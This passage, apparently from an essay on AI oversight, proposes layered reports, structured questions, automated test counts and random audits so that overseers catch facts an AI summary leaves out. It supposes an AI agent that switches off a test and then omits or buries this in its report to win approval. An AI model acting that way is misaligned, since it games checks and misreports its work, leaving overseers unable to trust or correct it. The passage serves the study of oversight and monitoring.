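A layered report opens with a short statement of the decisive facts, and the organization keeps the full record for anyone who wants to check it. American courts have a similar arrangement. As Albertazzi and colleagues note, courts admit or exclude evidence according to its relevance and the risk that it will confuse or prejudice. Jurors never hear the excluded evidence, so they don't have to try to ignore it, but lawyers can still put it on the record so that a higher court can review the judge's decision.

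The full record protects the overseer only if somebody reads it. Suppose she notices a decisive fact 95% of the time when it is in what she reads, but the short statement omits it in 20% of the cases where there is one. If she reads only the short statements, she catches 76% of the decisive facts (0.80 × 0.95). If she also reads the full record for a randomly chosen quarter of all reports, carefully enough to notice the fact at the same 95% rate, she catches about 81%. These checks find few of the omitted facts directly. They are more useful for showing her how often the short statements omit something, so that she can stop trusting a writer who omits too much.

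Layered reports are still only a proposed remedy for dilution. The overseer could reintroduce the problem by reading the full record before she judges the short statement. Recording her view of the short statement first would reduce that risk.

### When the AI system writes the short statement

If the AI system that did the work also writes the short statement, it decides which facts the overseer sees first. A system that pads out of habit may fill the statement with trivia, while one that pads to win approval could leave out the switched-off test and mention it only deep in the record. This omission could be worse than ordinary padding, because an overseer who believes the statement contains everything important has less reason to read further.

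Checking that every sentence is true would not expose the omission. Albertazzi and colleagues make a similar point about irrelevant details, which can pass a fact-check because they are accurate. The organization can make omissions easier to catch by writing the questions itself. If the form asks "Which tests did you switch off, skip or change?", a system that did any of these and answers "none" has made a false statement that someone can check. If it had only been asked to summarize the important points, it could have left this out without saying anything false.

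An overseer can answer some questions without relying on the agent. Ordinary testing software can count the tests run before and after the work and put the difference at the top of the report. This would reveal a switched-off test even if the agent never mentioned it, provided the agent could not alter the software or its output.

A different model could write the statement from the full record, but its mistakes might not be independent of the first model's. Suppose each model omits the decisive fact 20% of the time. If their omissions are unrelated, both will omit it only 4% of the time. But if both have learned to treat switched-off tests as routine, they could omit it in the same cases, and the second statement would add nothing. The second model also has to read the padded record, and irrelevant text can mislead models as well as people.

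These safeguards are also proposals, and they work best for dangers someone has foreseen. A question about switched-off tests won't reveal that the agent sent customer data to the wrong company. The form could end with an open question about what else might make a reader stop the work, but the answer would depend on what the system treats as important. Random checks of the full record are still needed to find facts nobody thought to ask about.
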